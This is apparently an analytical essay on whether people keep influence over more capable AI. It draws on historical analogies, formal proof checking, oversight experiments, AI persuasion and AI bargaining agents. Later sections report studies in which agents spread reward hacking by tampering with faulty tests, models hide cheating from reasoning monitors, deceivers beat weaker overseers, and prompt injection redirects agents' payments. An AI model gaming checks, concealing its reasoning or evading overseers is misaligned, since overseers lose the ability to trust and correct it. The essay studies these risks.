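The case is still weaker evidence about AI than it first appears. Racism was a large part of why settlers thought the rule didn't cover the Cherokee, and AI systems need not feel anything similar about people. Assadi also points out that the federal government lacked the police to keep settlers off Cherokee land. AI systems might be far easier to supervise than thousands of armed gold prospectors, at least if their supervisors wanted to protect people.

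### The Indian princes

British rule in India went differently, at least for princes. The British took over several Indian states in the 1840s and 1850s, including the large kingdom of Awadh in 1856. They stopped after the rebellion of 1857, because many princes had stayed loyal and governing through them was cheaper than replacing them. Some royal houses kept their lands until 1948, and Assadi cites them as evidence that conquerors seldom take everything. But these princes were useful to the British, who would otherwise have needed many more soldiers and officials.

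The later history of India's princely states more closely resembles the situation of people who have stopped being useful. More than 560 of these states existed when India became independent in 1947. According to GKToday's *Privy purse in India*, their rulers gave up sovereignty and state revenues between 1947 and 1949 in return for yearly tax-free payments. *Article 291* of the 1950 constitution guaranteed the money out of national funds. Hyderabad refused to join India, and the Indian army took it in 1948.

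The guarantee lasted little more than twenty years. In 1970 Indira Gandhi's government withdrew its recognition of the princes by presidential order, but the Supreme Court struck the order down. Gandhi then won a large majority in the 1971 election and changed the constitution. The Parliament of India's *Constitution (Twenty-sixth Amendment) Act, 1971* (1971) ended the payments on 28 December that year. The government said that privileges with no current function did not belong in an equal society.

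Few other Indians had ever ruled a state, so few had reason to fear similar treatment. The princes remained citizens, though. They could still own property under the same law as everyone else, and several won seats in parliament. This supports Hanson's point that a special law for a weak group is easier to drop than a law the strong also rely on.

It is less comforting if people own most of the land and do none of the work. AI systems might then see ordinary ownership the way many of Indira Gandhi's voters saw the princes' payments, and think it fair to end it, without any ill will toward people. The princes could also fall back on getting jobs, going into business or standing for election.

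### Kings and the Amish

Some groups have kept a comfortable legal position long after losing power. European monarchs are the usual example, but counting only the surviving monarchies leaves out those that were abolished. In 1914, France, Switzerland and Portugal were the only sizeable republics in Europe. Today only ten European countries have a hereditary monarch. Several kings lost their thrones through war or revolution, and voters abolished the monarchy in Italy in 1946 and in Greece in 1974.

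The monarchies that lasted mostly gave up power before anyone had to take it. Sweden's present constitution, which came into force in 1975, gives the king no part in choosing a government. Swedish voters would gain very little by taking the palaces as well, and many of them like having a king. Such affection can protect people for generations, but it comes from other humans who grew up with the institution.

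The Amish are a Christian group of about 400,000, nearly all in the United States, who avoid much modern technology. They own good farmland, which their neighbours could easily take by force but don't. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the Supreme Court even let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade, although state law required attendance until 16.

The Amish traditionally avoid going to court. Outsiders who cared about religious freedom, including a Lutheran minister, organised and paid for their legal defence. The Amish could do little for them in return, but a ruling against the Amish could also have weakened the rights of other churches. This is probably the best historical evidence that AI systems might punish on people's behalf.

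The rule protected the Amish because stronger parties wanted it for themselves too. The judges and campaigners had families and religions, and could imagine losing a similar case. An AI system may not want to raise children or worship, and may have nothing to fear from a ruling that stops people from doing so. The Amish also pay taxes, sell furniture and food that their neighbours want, and can vote. People who could do none of these things would depend more on sympathy.

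### Whether AI systems could act as one bloc

Colonial powers often fought one another, and weaker peoples sometimes benefited. Humans might likewise be safer if AI systems could not unite against them. Assadi doubts that AI systems would unite, because of two obstacles from bargaining theory.

One is hidden information. Suppose two AI systems, Red and Blue, consider seizing human land worth 100 and dividing it. If they fight over it, each loses 10. Red knows whether it is strong, and would win 80% of the time, or weak, and would win only half the time. Fighting is therefore worth 70 to a strong Red and 40 to a weak one. Blue cannot tell which it faces. If Blue offers 70, Red always accepts and Blue keeps 30. If Blue offers 40, a weak Red accepts and Blue keeps 60, but a strong Red fights and Blue gets 10 on average. If Red is equally likely to be strong or weak, the low offer brings Blue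 35 on average, so Blue makes it, and they fight half the time. A strong Red cannot prevent this by saying that it is strong, because a weak Red would say the same thing, and real proof might reveal the methods that make it strong.

The other obstacle is weak commitment. Suppose Blue agrees to an equal division, but Red's half has the power stations. In a few years Red might be strong enough to take the rest, whatever it promised. If Blue expects this, it may refuse the deal.

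Inspecting each other's minds would help with both problems, since it could reveal how strong Red was and whether it meant to keep its word. Assadi thinks neural networks are too opaque for this, but Yudkowsky and Soares answer that AI systems could redesign themselves to be easier to read. They accept that this would be a lot of trouble, but think it would be worth it to be able to guarantee promises.

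Assadi is probably right about current systems, whose intentions human researchers cannot reliably read from their parameters. It is much harder to say what AI systems could do once they did this research themselves. Many agents may also be copies of the same few models, which would help them predict one another.

However, AI systems could leave people out without completely solving either problem. Settlers in Georgia kept secrets from one another and broke promises, but they agreed about whose land deeds counted. The lottery also let them divide the land without anyone revealing how strong he was. A state government had to run the lottery, and AI systems would need something similar. Without it, they might go to war with one another, which could be as bad for people as being robbed.

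### How cheating spreads among AI agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence about how AI agents come to share a standard, though it is not about property. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Each agent got a programming problem with several tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass them all. Agents were instructed not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular ones, and to stop and explain if they could not finish. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

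Many of the agents worked in teams with a shared record of their submissions. An automatic check usually labelled each entry "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not. The results below come from several experiments with one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna.

| Situation | Share of agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| Record shows only honest work | 4% |
| Record shows a teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
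| Same kind of cheat, but a note says an audit reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| An AI reviewer has judged the cheat, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

Even in teams whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling them that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again 70% of the time on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one.

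Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Every agent could see the work of six neighbours, and nothing was labelled. When honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% within three more rounds. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem, so the cheating did not always last.

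These agents had the rule in their instructions, but most of them gave more weight to what the team seemed to accept. If AI systems treated laws that protect people in the same way, they could stop following those laws after a few violations that nobody reversed, even if the laws were never repealed. The systems would not need to conspire, or do any of the bargaining that Assadi thinks would be difficult.

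But copying a cheat is very different from robbing someone. Vaid's agents had no victim in front of them. They could also see from the record how to pass a test that honest code could not pass, so many may have copied a useful method instead of following a norm. In most experiments, the experimenters planted the first cheat. Agents can also do more than imitate. In August 2026, the evaluation organisation METR reported that AI agents had coordinated in ways nobody had authorised.

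The models behaved differently. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, since another study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's. Still, differences like these make AI systems less likely to act as a single bloc, and some might defend a rule that others had stopped following.

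AI systems that wanted to protect human property would probably have the best chance if they objected to the first seizure, before other systems came to treat it as normal. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat about a cheat that carried no label, only 20% of the agents that saw it went on to cheat. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite the same warning.

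## Whether people can follow and check what more capable AI tells them

A warning that someone has broken a rule helps only if people can tell whether it is true, and they may depend on AI systems for much of the evidence. Landowners would also ask AI systems what their land was worth, and ministers would ask them what a law would do. How much influence people kept would depend partly on how well they could follow and check the answers.

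Suppose a town council asks an AI whether to repair an old bridge or replace it, and it recommends a new one. A councillor who understands the reasons can see that the case for a new bridge depends on the heaviest lorries, and can suggest sending those lorries another way. Understanding gives people the most influence, because it lets them add options and argue about what the town should want.

People can sometimes check an AI's work without understanding it. A town council that can't follow the engineering behind an AI's bridge design can still park loaded lorries on the finished bridge before opening it. This test lets the council reject a weak bridge, but it doesn't show whether the town needed a new one.

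The council might also notice that the system is misleading it, perhaps because the system never mentioned a cheap repair and has recommended the same builder five times. The council can then stop relying on the system, though it may not know what to do about the bridge.

People can have any of these abilities without the others. The councillors could follow every step of an argument that left out the cheap repair, and a bridge could pass its test even if nobody needed it.

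### What a proof checker guarantees

People can check AI's work best in mathematics, which is also one of the fields where AI is furthest ahead of them. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments, with no explanatory paper. A day later the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026).

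A Lean proof spells out every step, and a program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. This check requires neither insight nor trust in the author. Similarly, finding that 2,021 is 43 × 47 takes some searching, but anyone can check the multiplication, whether a child or a superintelligence found the factors. A proof checker therefore works about equally well however far the author's ability exceeds the reader's.

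People still have to make sure that the computer checked the right statement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026). Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers if *n* is at least 3. Someone who writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers" has written a false statement, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would notice this mistake because nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that made a theorem too easy to prove might go unnoticed.

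In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, many with Lean code. Buzzard counts about 38 results, out of 290 with code, whose code doesn't even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never said it did, but a reader who saw only that the paper came with checked code could easily have assumed so.

Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. The company Axiom Math produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups. To know what the proof establishes, someone must read about 5,600 lines of definitions. Many of these describe the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the sporadic group definitions carefully.

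The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case, because experts had already written its statement into Mathlib and vetted it. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Lean's kernel had already had a bug that could have let a false proof through, so the community also ran the proof through several other checkers. Two of these come with a formal proof, relative to standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem.

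Proofs in ordinary prose are much harder to check, even when a person wrote them for other people to read. On the day of Alpöge's release, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, written without AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. Within about eight hours of Vakil's post, several readers had reported problems they found with the help of AI.

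A Lean proof and a written proof of the same theorem may also follow different arguments. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow does not match the written one. The theorem is true either way, but someone who read the written proof to learn why would be studying an argument that no computer had checked.

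### What the checker leaves unexplained

Reading all 17 million lines at ten seconds each, 40 hours a week, would take almost 23 years. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which would take just over five weeks at the same speed. Ten seconds is rarely enough to understand a line, though. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six kernels accepted this version. Sernau's team also posted a clearer, "readable" edition that is about four times as long.

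No readable paper exists yet. Alpöge first said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted this was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real figure at 60,000. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide using Claude and two other AI tools. It reduces the main part of the argument to thirteen hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, but doesn't prove any of them outright. He had the draft ready two days after Alpöge's release, which suggests that AI can speed up human understanding as well as get ahead of it.

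For now, mathematicians know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but "we don't even know why", as Buzzard puts it in a quotation in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) predicts an arduous journey to "rigorous human understanding". The institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, says its prize rules are based on principles of both correctness and the broad acceptance that comes from understanding.

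De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *After Math*, distinguish a logical proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can use elsewhere. Proofs used to be both, because nobody could write a very complicated proof without first grasping why the theorem was true. De Toffoli and Duede conclude that an answer without an intelligible proof doesn't really solve a mathematical problem.

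This seems too strong, because people can do a lot with an answer alone. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, whose reliability depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge proved the form of that hypothesis that the test needs, so programmers can now rely on the test without reading the proof. But De Toffoli and Duede are right that an answer is much less useful to someone deciding what to work on next. If only AI systems know which ideas made the proof work, people have to rely on them to judge which other problems those ideas might solve.

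Better explanations would help, but AI systems are not yet good at writing them. The mathematician Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, complains that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivial steps and rush through or even obscure the most original part. He also thinks a proof can be too polished. Human authors usually leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. If an AI system removes all such signs, the proof becomes easier to read but harder to learn from. Similarly, a minister could not tell from a smooth budget briefing which assumption was shaky.

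Tao also expects the number of proofs to become a problem, because AI systems may produce verified proofs faster than people can write clear explanations of them, and may produce clear explanations faster than people can absorb them. Another leading mathematician, Akshay Venkatesh, worries that mathematicians will lose direct experience of understanding, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). That loss would make them less able to follow later proofs.

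However, a result that is hard to find doesn't always need a long proof. A single counterexample, for instance, is enough to refute a general claim. In the eighteenth century Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that four positive fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin refuted this in a two-sentence paper, with a counterexample found by computer search: 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. Anyone with a calculator can confirm it.

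On the day Alpöge released his proof, Tao ranked three new results that Alpöge had worked on with AI by how well people had digested them, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof about the Euler equations of fluid flow was already readable. The Navier–Stokes proof followed a broadly clear strategy but needed a proper write-up, and the Riemann proof was the least digested. A proof's readability therefore depends on the problem and on how much work people put into explaining it, as well as on the capability gap between people and AI.

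### Why politics has no proof checker

People can check a proof because they agree on the axioms and on what the theorem says. They can't check the claim that a new tax will make the country better off in the same way, because they disagree about what "better off" means and the claim rests on guesses about how millions of people and AI systems will react. Jones (2026) makes a similar distinction between AI systems in *Taming AI*. An engineer can use known diagnoses to test a system that reads medical scans, but there is no single correct standard for testing a general-purpose AI.

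A government could check whether its AI adviser's predictions came true. This works well for weather forecasts, which come every day, but would take too long for yearly budgets. A reasonably reliable test needs about 150 yes-or-no predictions to tell an adviser that is right 60% of the time from one that tosses a coin. At one prediction per budget, that would take 150 years. A good record might also mean little if the adviser was honest about most questions but misleading about the few that affected its own power.

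Governments can make some political claims easier to check by trying a policy in twenty randomly chosen towns before adopting it everywhere, or by asking for predictions about things anyone can count. But an AI system may then try to improve the count itself. If a health ministry judges its AI by the length of the waiting list, the system can shorten the list by making it harder to join. Tao warns that AI tools are unusually good at finding the gap between a measure and what it is supposed to measure.

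Proof checkers could also play a larger role in public life. Hales (2026) recalls in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took some 20 work-years. In 2026 AI wrote a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. If formal proofs became this quick to write, a country could demand one for the software that counts its votes or calculates its pensions. Such a proof would guarantee that the program followed the rules as written, but citizens would still have to read the rules and decide whether they were fair. Buzzard says nobody can skip this step in mathematics either.

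### Learning from stronger players

The chess program AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and plays far better than any person. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to find ideas that AlphaZero used and people didn't, and to teach them to people.

AlphaZero explores many possible continuations of the game before it moves. Schut and colleagues compared the continuations it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for patterns in its internal activity that were consistently stronger for the preferred ones. Each pattern was a candidate for a new concept. Many were no use because players already knew them or they applied to only one position.

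To find the useful ones, the researchers tried to teach each candidate to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by showing it example positions. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of the rest because human games could account for them about as well as AlphaZero's own games could, which left fewer than one in 50 of the original candidates.

Four top grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts, saw what AlphaZero would play, and tried new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often in the new positions than in the first set. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook on the side of the board where most of the play is. AlphaZero instead brings its queen back to the first rank to regroup its pieces on the other side. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated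 such plans.

This is encouraging, because the grandmasters learned from examples alone, without explanations. But there were only four of them, all among the best players alive. There was also no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Matching AlphaZero's move in a puzzle is much easier than knowing when to use the idea in a game. And since the researchers kept only ideas that a weaker program could learn, the study doesn't show how many of AlphaZero's ideas people couldn't learn.

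*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) examined over 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. The study used a Go program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the moves the program would have made. Professionals played significantly better after AI overtook them in 2016. They also tried more moves that no one had recorded before, and these tended to be better than the new moves of earlier years.

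A before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, though the timing makes AI the most likely one. It is harder to tell whether the players understood more or remembered more. An AI program did the scoring, so a player who memorised a program's opening moves would score better even without knowing why they worked. In another study of professional Go, Sukwoong Choi and colleagues found that players improved most in the early part of the game, where memorised moves are most useful, and that young players improved more than older ones.

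In both games, people learned a good deal from AI but still lost to it. A professional today can follow more of a program's play than one could in 2016, but would be unwise to overrule it. The programs were also unusually safe to learn from, because they had no incentive to mislead people.

### How checking fares as the gap grows

A reader who can't run a proof checker has to judge an argument by reading it. For the 2024 paper *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to solve school mathematics problems. When they rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became harder to follow, and people who checked them under time pressure made nearly twice as many mistakes.

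The researchers then added a small model that judged whether solutions were correct. They trained the larger model to play two roles, writing correct solutions that convinced the judge and wrong ones that fooled it. Over several rounds the judge became harder to fool, and people found the correct solutions easier to check. But the larger model gained only about half as much accuracy as it did when trained only to get correct answers. A company whose rivals sold more accurate models would be tempted to skip this training. The study also used problems that the human checkers could have solved themselves.

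*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, measured what happens when the overseer is weaker. Language models of different strengths played games in which one tried to deceive and another tried to prevent it. The researchers measured the gap between them in Elo points, the scale that chess players use for their ratings. At a gap of 400 points, a weaker chess player would expect to score about 9% against the stronger one. The overseers did as follows at that gap:

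| Game | Overseer succeeded |
|---|---|
| Debate over a true and a false answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia, in which players must find the hidden culprits | 13.5% |
| Finding a back door hidden in computer code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

In three of the games, the overseer did little better than the weaker chess player would. The overseer's success rate was much higher in Debate, where guessing between the two answers would be right half the time. Success rates fell further as the capability gap widened.

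These are artificial games between language models, so the exact rates are weak evidence of how well people could oversee AI. A low detection rate might also be good enough in some situations. If an AI system needed to take 20 forbidden steps to seize power, and overseers had an independent 10% chance of catching each one, they would have an 88% chance of catching at least one, compared with 10% if it needed only a single step. But the chances would probably not be independent, since an AI system that found one trick its overseers missed could use it 20 times.

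Lean's kernel is far less capable than Claude, but this hardly matters when it checks the Riemann proof, because it applies a rule that cleverness can't get round. Overseers in Mafia have no such rule and must judge how plausible a story sounds, which a cleverer opponent can influence. People with a sound test could therefore keep checking AI systems far more capable than themselves, but where they rely on judgment, they could lose that ability while the gap in capability is still fairly small.

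Overseers can also sometimes read a model's plan before the model carries it out, because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, mostly in ordinary language. In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that a monitor that could read a model's reasoning caught far more of the model's cheating on programming tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. In some cases the model had written in its reasoning that it would cheat.

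When the researchers penalised the model for thinking about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. Models also leave out parts of their reasoning without such training. In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers added hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

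All these models are several generations old, and newer ones may disclose more of their reasoning, or less. Developers could accidentally lose readable reasoning by rewarding a model for reasoning that looks good or by letting it think in a form more efficient than words. A model might also write readable reasoning that has little to do with what it does. Jones makes the same point about explanations in general, that a system can sound reasonable and still behave in ways nobody intended.

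### Clear communication can also steer people

An AI system that is easy to understand may not leave people with more influence, because whoever can explain things well can usually persuade well too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), describes three experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds. The experiments covered 707 issues and compared people's views before and after the discussions.

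Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and telling it which strategy to use increased its persuasiveness by up to 27%. Tailoring arguments to the individual and using a bigger model both mattered less than many people had feared. Filling the conversation with facts and figures worked best.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 claims that the models made. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. People may therefore not be able to protect themselves by asking AI systems for clear, specific evidence, since specific evidence persuaded people and some of it was false. Checking that evidence also takes time. If a model made 20 factual claims in a ten-minute chat and each took five minutes to look up, a voter would need an hour and forty minutes to check them all.

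Persuasive AI can also be accurate. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in *Science* that conversations with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20% on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker evaluated 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. These people changed their minds for good reasons, as they might have after talking to a patient expert.

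The *Science* experiments also overstate how much an AI system could sway an election. Participants were paid to talk to a chatbot, whereas most voters ignore political messages or hear from both sides. Bigger models were only slightly more persuasive, so there is little sign so far that persuasiveness rises steeply with general ability. But the models of 2025 were far from superintelligent, so this is weak evidence about much more capable ones.

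A model can also learn to mislead people without anyone intending it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, a standard method for making chatbots helpful. The models became more convincing but no better at the tasks. After the training, people judging answers under time limits approved wrong ones 24 percentage points more often on reading questions and 18 points more often on programming. The models picked more persuasive evidence for wrong answers and wrote faulty programs whose errors were harder to spot.

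In such cases, people's sense of having understood an answer is no longer a good guide to whether it is true. A mathematician who feels convinced by an argument can check it with the proof assistant Lean, but a voter who feels convinced about a pension reform can only look up a few of the figures, wait several years for the results, or ask a different AI system and then decide whether to trust its answer.

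## Whether AI agents acting for people can make up for the gap

People might not need to match a superintelligence if each had an equally capable AI delegate, meaning an AI agent that negotiates, votes, invests or argues on a person's behalf. Someone who knows no law can win a case against a large company by hiring a good lawyer. Similarly, a voter who can't check one AI system's pension figures could ask a different one to check them.

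*What Success Might Look Like* describes a scenario in which a woman called Alice has her own copy of a superintelligence, Bob, as her delegate. Bob looks after her and carries out her plans. She can't follow the details of what her company does, but she is "meaningfully in control" of it, and her society controls its own future.

### Using the same strategies as unaligned AI

Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives the best-known argument that AI agents acting for people could make up for the gap. Suppose unaligned AI systems, whose aims conflict with people's, control 1% of the world's resources, and people control the other 99%. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the unaligned systems and equally capable AI of its own. If the unaligned systems can gain influence by building factories, buying land or lobbying governments, each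 group's AI can do the same. All 100 parties are in the same position, so people should end up with about 99% of the influence.

The term "strategy-stealing" comes from game theory. In the board game Hex, an extra piece never hurts the player who owns it. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could place a piece anywhere and then follow that strategy. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. People's own AI systems could work out the same plans as an unaligned AI, so people could copy it without seeing what it was doing.

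People do not yet know what they will want in a thousand years. Christiano therefore proposes that their AI systems gather flexible influence, such as money, knowledge and security, which people can later use for whatever they decide. An AI system could start doing this without a full account of its owner's values.

The argument is about keeping a share of influence, so it offers little to people who start without one. If ten billionaires held all 99%, nearly everyone would still have no influence, even though humanity as a whole had kept its share.

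### Where people are at a disadvantage

Christiano lists many ways the assumption could fail, the first being that people may be unable to build aligned AI as capable as unaligned AI. He thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*, podcast interview). He hopes AI systems will find a solution while they are rapidly improving, but people would then be relying on AI systems of uncertain loyalty to design loyal ones.

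People also need food, clean air and a tolerable climate, which take resources to provide. An AI that needed only chips and electricity could threaten people with a plague that would do it little harm. A delegate that copied that AI's investments still couldn't make its owner immune to the plague. Christiano notes that AIs may be vulnerable too, since machines depend on complicated infrastructure that people could threaten in return.

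A rival can also defeat a loyal delegate by changing what its owner wants. If the delegate does whatever its owner asks, the rival can persuade the owner to give his money away. The owner could protect himself by talking to strangers only through his delegate, but he might not want to live like that. An unaligned AI with a fixed goal doesn't have this weakness, because it has no owner to persuade.

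*Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) describes a lecture in which Christiano returned to this danger. An AI resisting human control could recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether to blame the AI, the government or the technology companies. Some might then tell their delegates, even perfectly loyal ones, to support the wrong side.

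AI systems with simple, explicit goals might also cooperate more easily than people. They could agree to pursue a mixture of their goals, whereas people who own something together usually have to keep arguing about how to run it. Some AI systems might take risks that people would refuse.

People also care about things other than future influence, such as holidays. Suppose the unaligned AI spends everything it has on gaining influence, while people spend a tenth of what they have. In Christiano's example, the AI would then compete with 1 unit against 9.9 and end up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. People would still have most of the influence, but if this happened every decade, their share would keep shrinking, much as it would if their investments earned lower returns.

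### Bargaining over trucks and buildings

AI agents might give people more influence over their own streets even if they did little for humanity's share of the universe. Séb Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* builds on economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. Bargaining usually costs too much because people have to find everyone affected, agree on terms and enforce them, so governments impose blunt rules instead. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, expects AI agents to make this kind of bargaining cheap.

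In one of Krier's examples, a family's agent asks a high price for letting diesel trucks use the street because the family's child has asthma. If a detour would cost a truck $3 and the households on the street would accept $2 in total, the truck's agent would pay them and the truck would drive through. If the family with the asthmatic child wanted $5, the truck would take the detour. The households' agents would let a neighbour in labour use the street free, because their owners would want her to reach the hospital.

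This bargain assumes that residents have a right to clean air. If trucks instead had the right to use the street, the family would have to pay the driver to stay away. Krier accepts that deciding who starts with which right is a political choice, and that a poor farmer might sell a right cheaply because he needs the money now. Krier would therefore settle some questions by giving everyone an equal vote, whatever they own.

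A more technical difficulty is that some people may hold out for more money. Krier suggests that homeowners could form a club in which each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept to put up with, say, an ugly new building. The software then makes the developer a single offer and pays everyone the same amount. Krier argues that homeowners would do best to enter an honest figure, since too high a figure risks losing the deal.

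This isn't always true. Suppose nine homeowners would accept $10,000, the tenth would accept $12,000, and all of them get the highest figure that anyone enters. If the developer is willing to pay $200,000 in total, the tenth can enter $20,000 and the deal still goes through. A very capable delegate would be better than a person at guessing the developer's limit, so it could make holding out more common. Krier would also tax people based on the price they name, which should help discourage exaggeration.

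Krier doesn't expect agents to replace the state. Courts would still have to enforce the bargains, and governments would still have to stop anyone from releasing a deadly virus, which no payment could make acceptable. An agent also couldn't force a government to keep its promises, though Krier thinks public records of prices and payments would make it harder to steal from people.

Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, imagines AI agents as "faithful representatives" that can cheaply negotiate and verify for people. *AI Mediators* (2026) argues that agents designed separately for each side may not produce good results for society, and that some form of mediation should shape their design to make outcomes fairer and more efficient.

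### What happened when AI agents bargained

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had language models buy and sell 100 real consumer products. Only the seller's agent knew the wholesale cost. Some models got significantly better deals for their users than others, and OpenAI's o3 did much better than the older GPT-3.5. Agents sometimes spent more than the buyer's budget or accepted unreasonable terms. The buyers and sellers were simulated, so the study could not test whether real people would notice a loss.

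A competition led by researchers at MIT tested the value of good instructions. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2025) invited people from around the world to write instructions for negotiating agents, then ran more than 180,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, and dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some entrants used prompt injection, which means hiding commands in a message to get the other side's AI to obey them. A person whose agent obeyed such commands might notice nothing wrong except a disappointing price.

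Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace (2025) simulated a market with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The best models came close to the best possible results for customers when searching was easy, but did much worse as the market grew. All the models tended to accept the first offer, so responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Some models could also be manipulated. Prompt injection could redirect all of GPT-4o's payments to dishonest sellers, while Claude Sonnet 4 resisted it. These customers were simulated too, so the experiment couldn't test whether people would have noticed these problems.

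In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real people's belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee got $100 to spend and an agent that haggled without asking them for approval. In the version of the market whose deals were real, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later handed over the goods.

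The company ran the market three more times without any exchange of goods. In two of the four versions, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. The employees didn't know this when they judged the results.

| | Result of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Number of deals | About 2 more per person |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
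| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Fairness rating (4 is the middle of a 7-point scale) | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its owner about an eighth of that. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

The people who lost money did not seem to notice. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, which could easily be chance. The group was too small to rule out a modest preference, and someone glad to sell a broken bike may not care much about $27. Anthropic cautions that the price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

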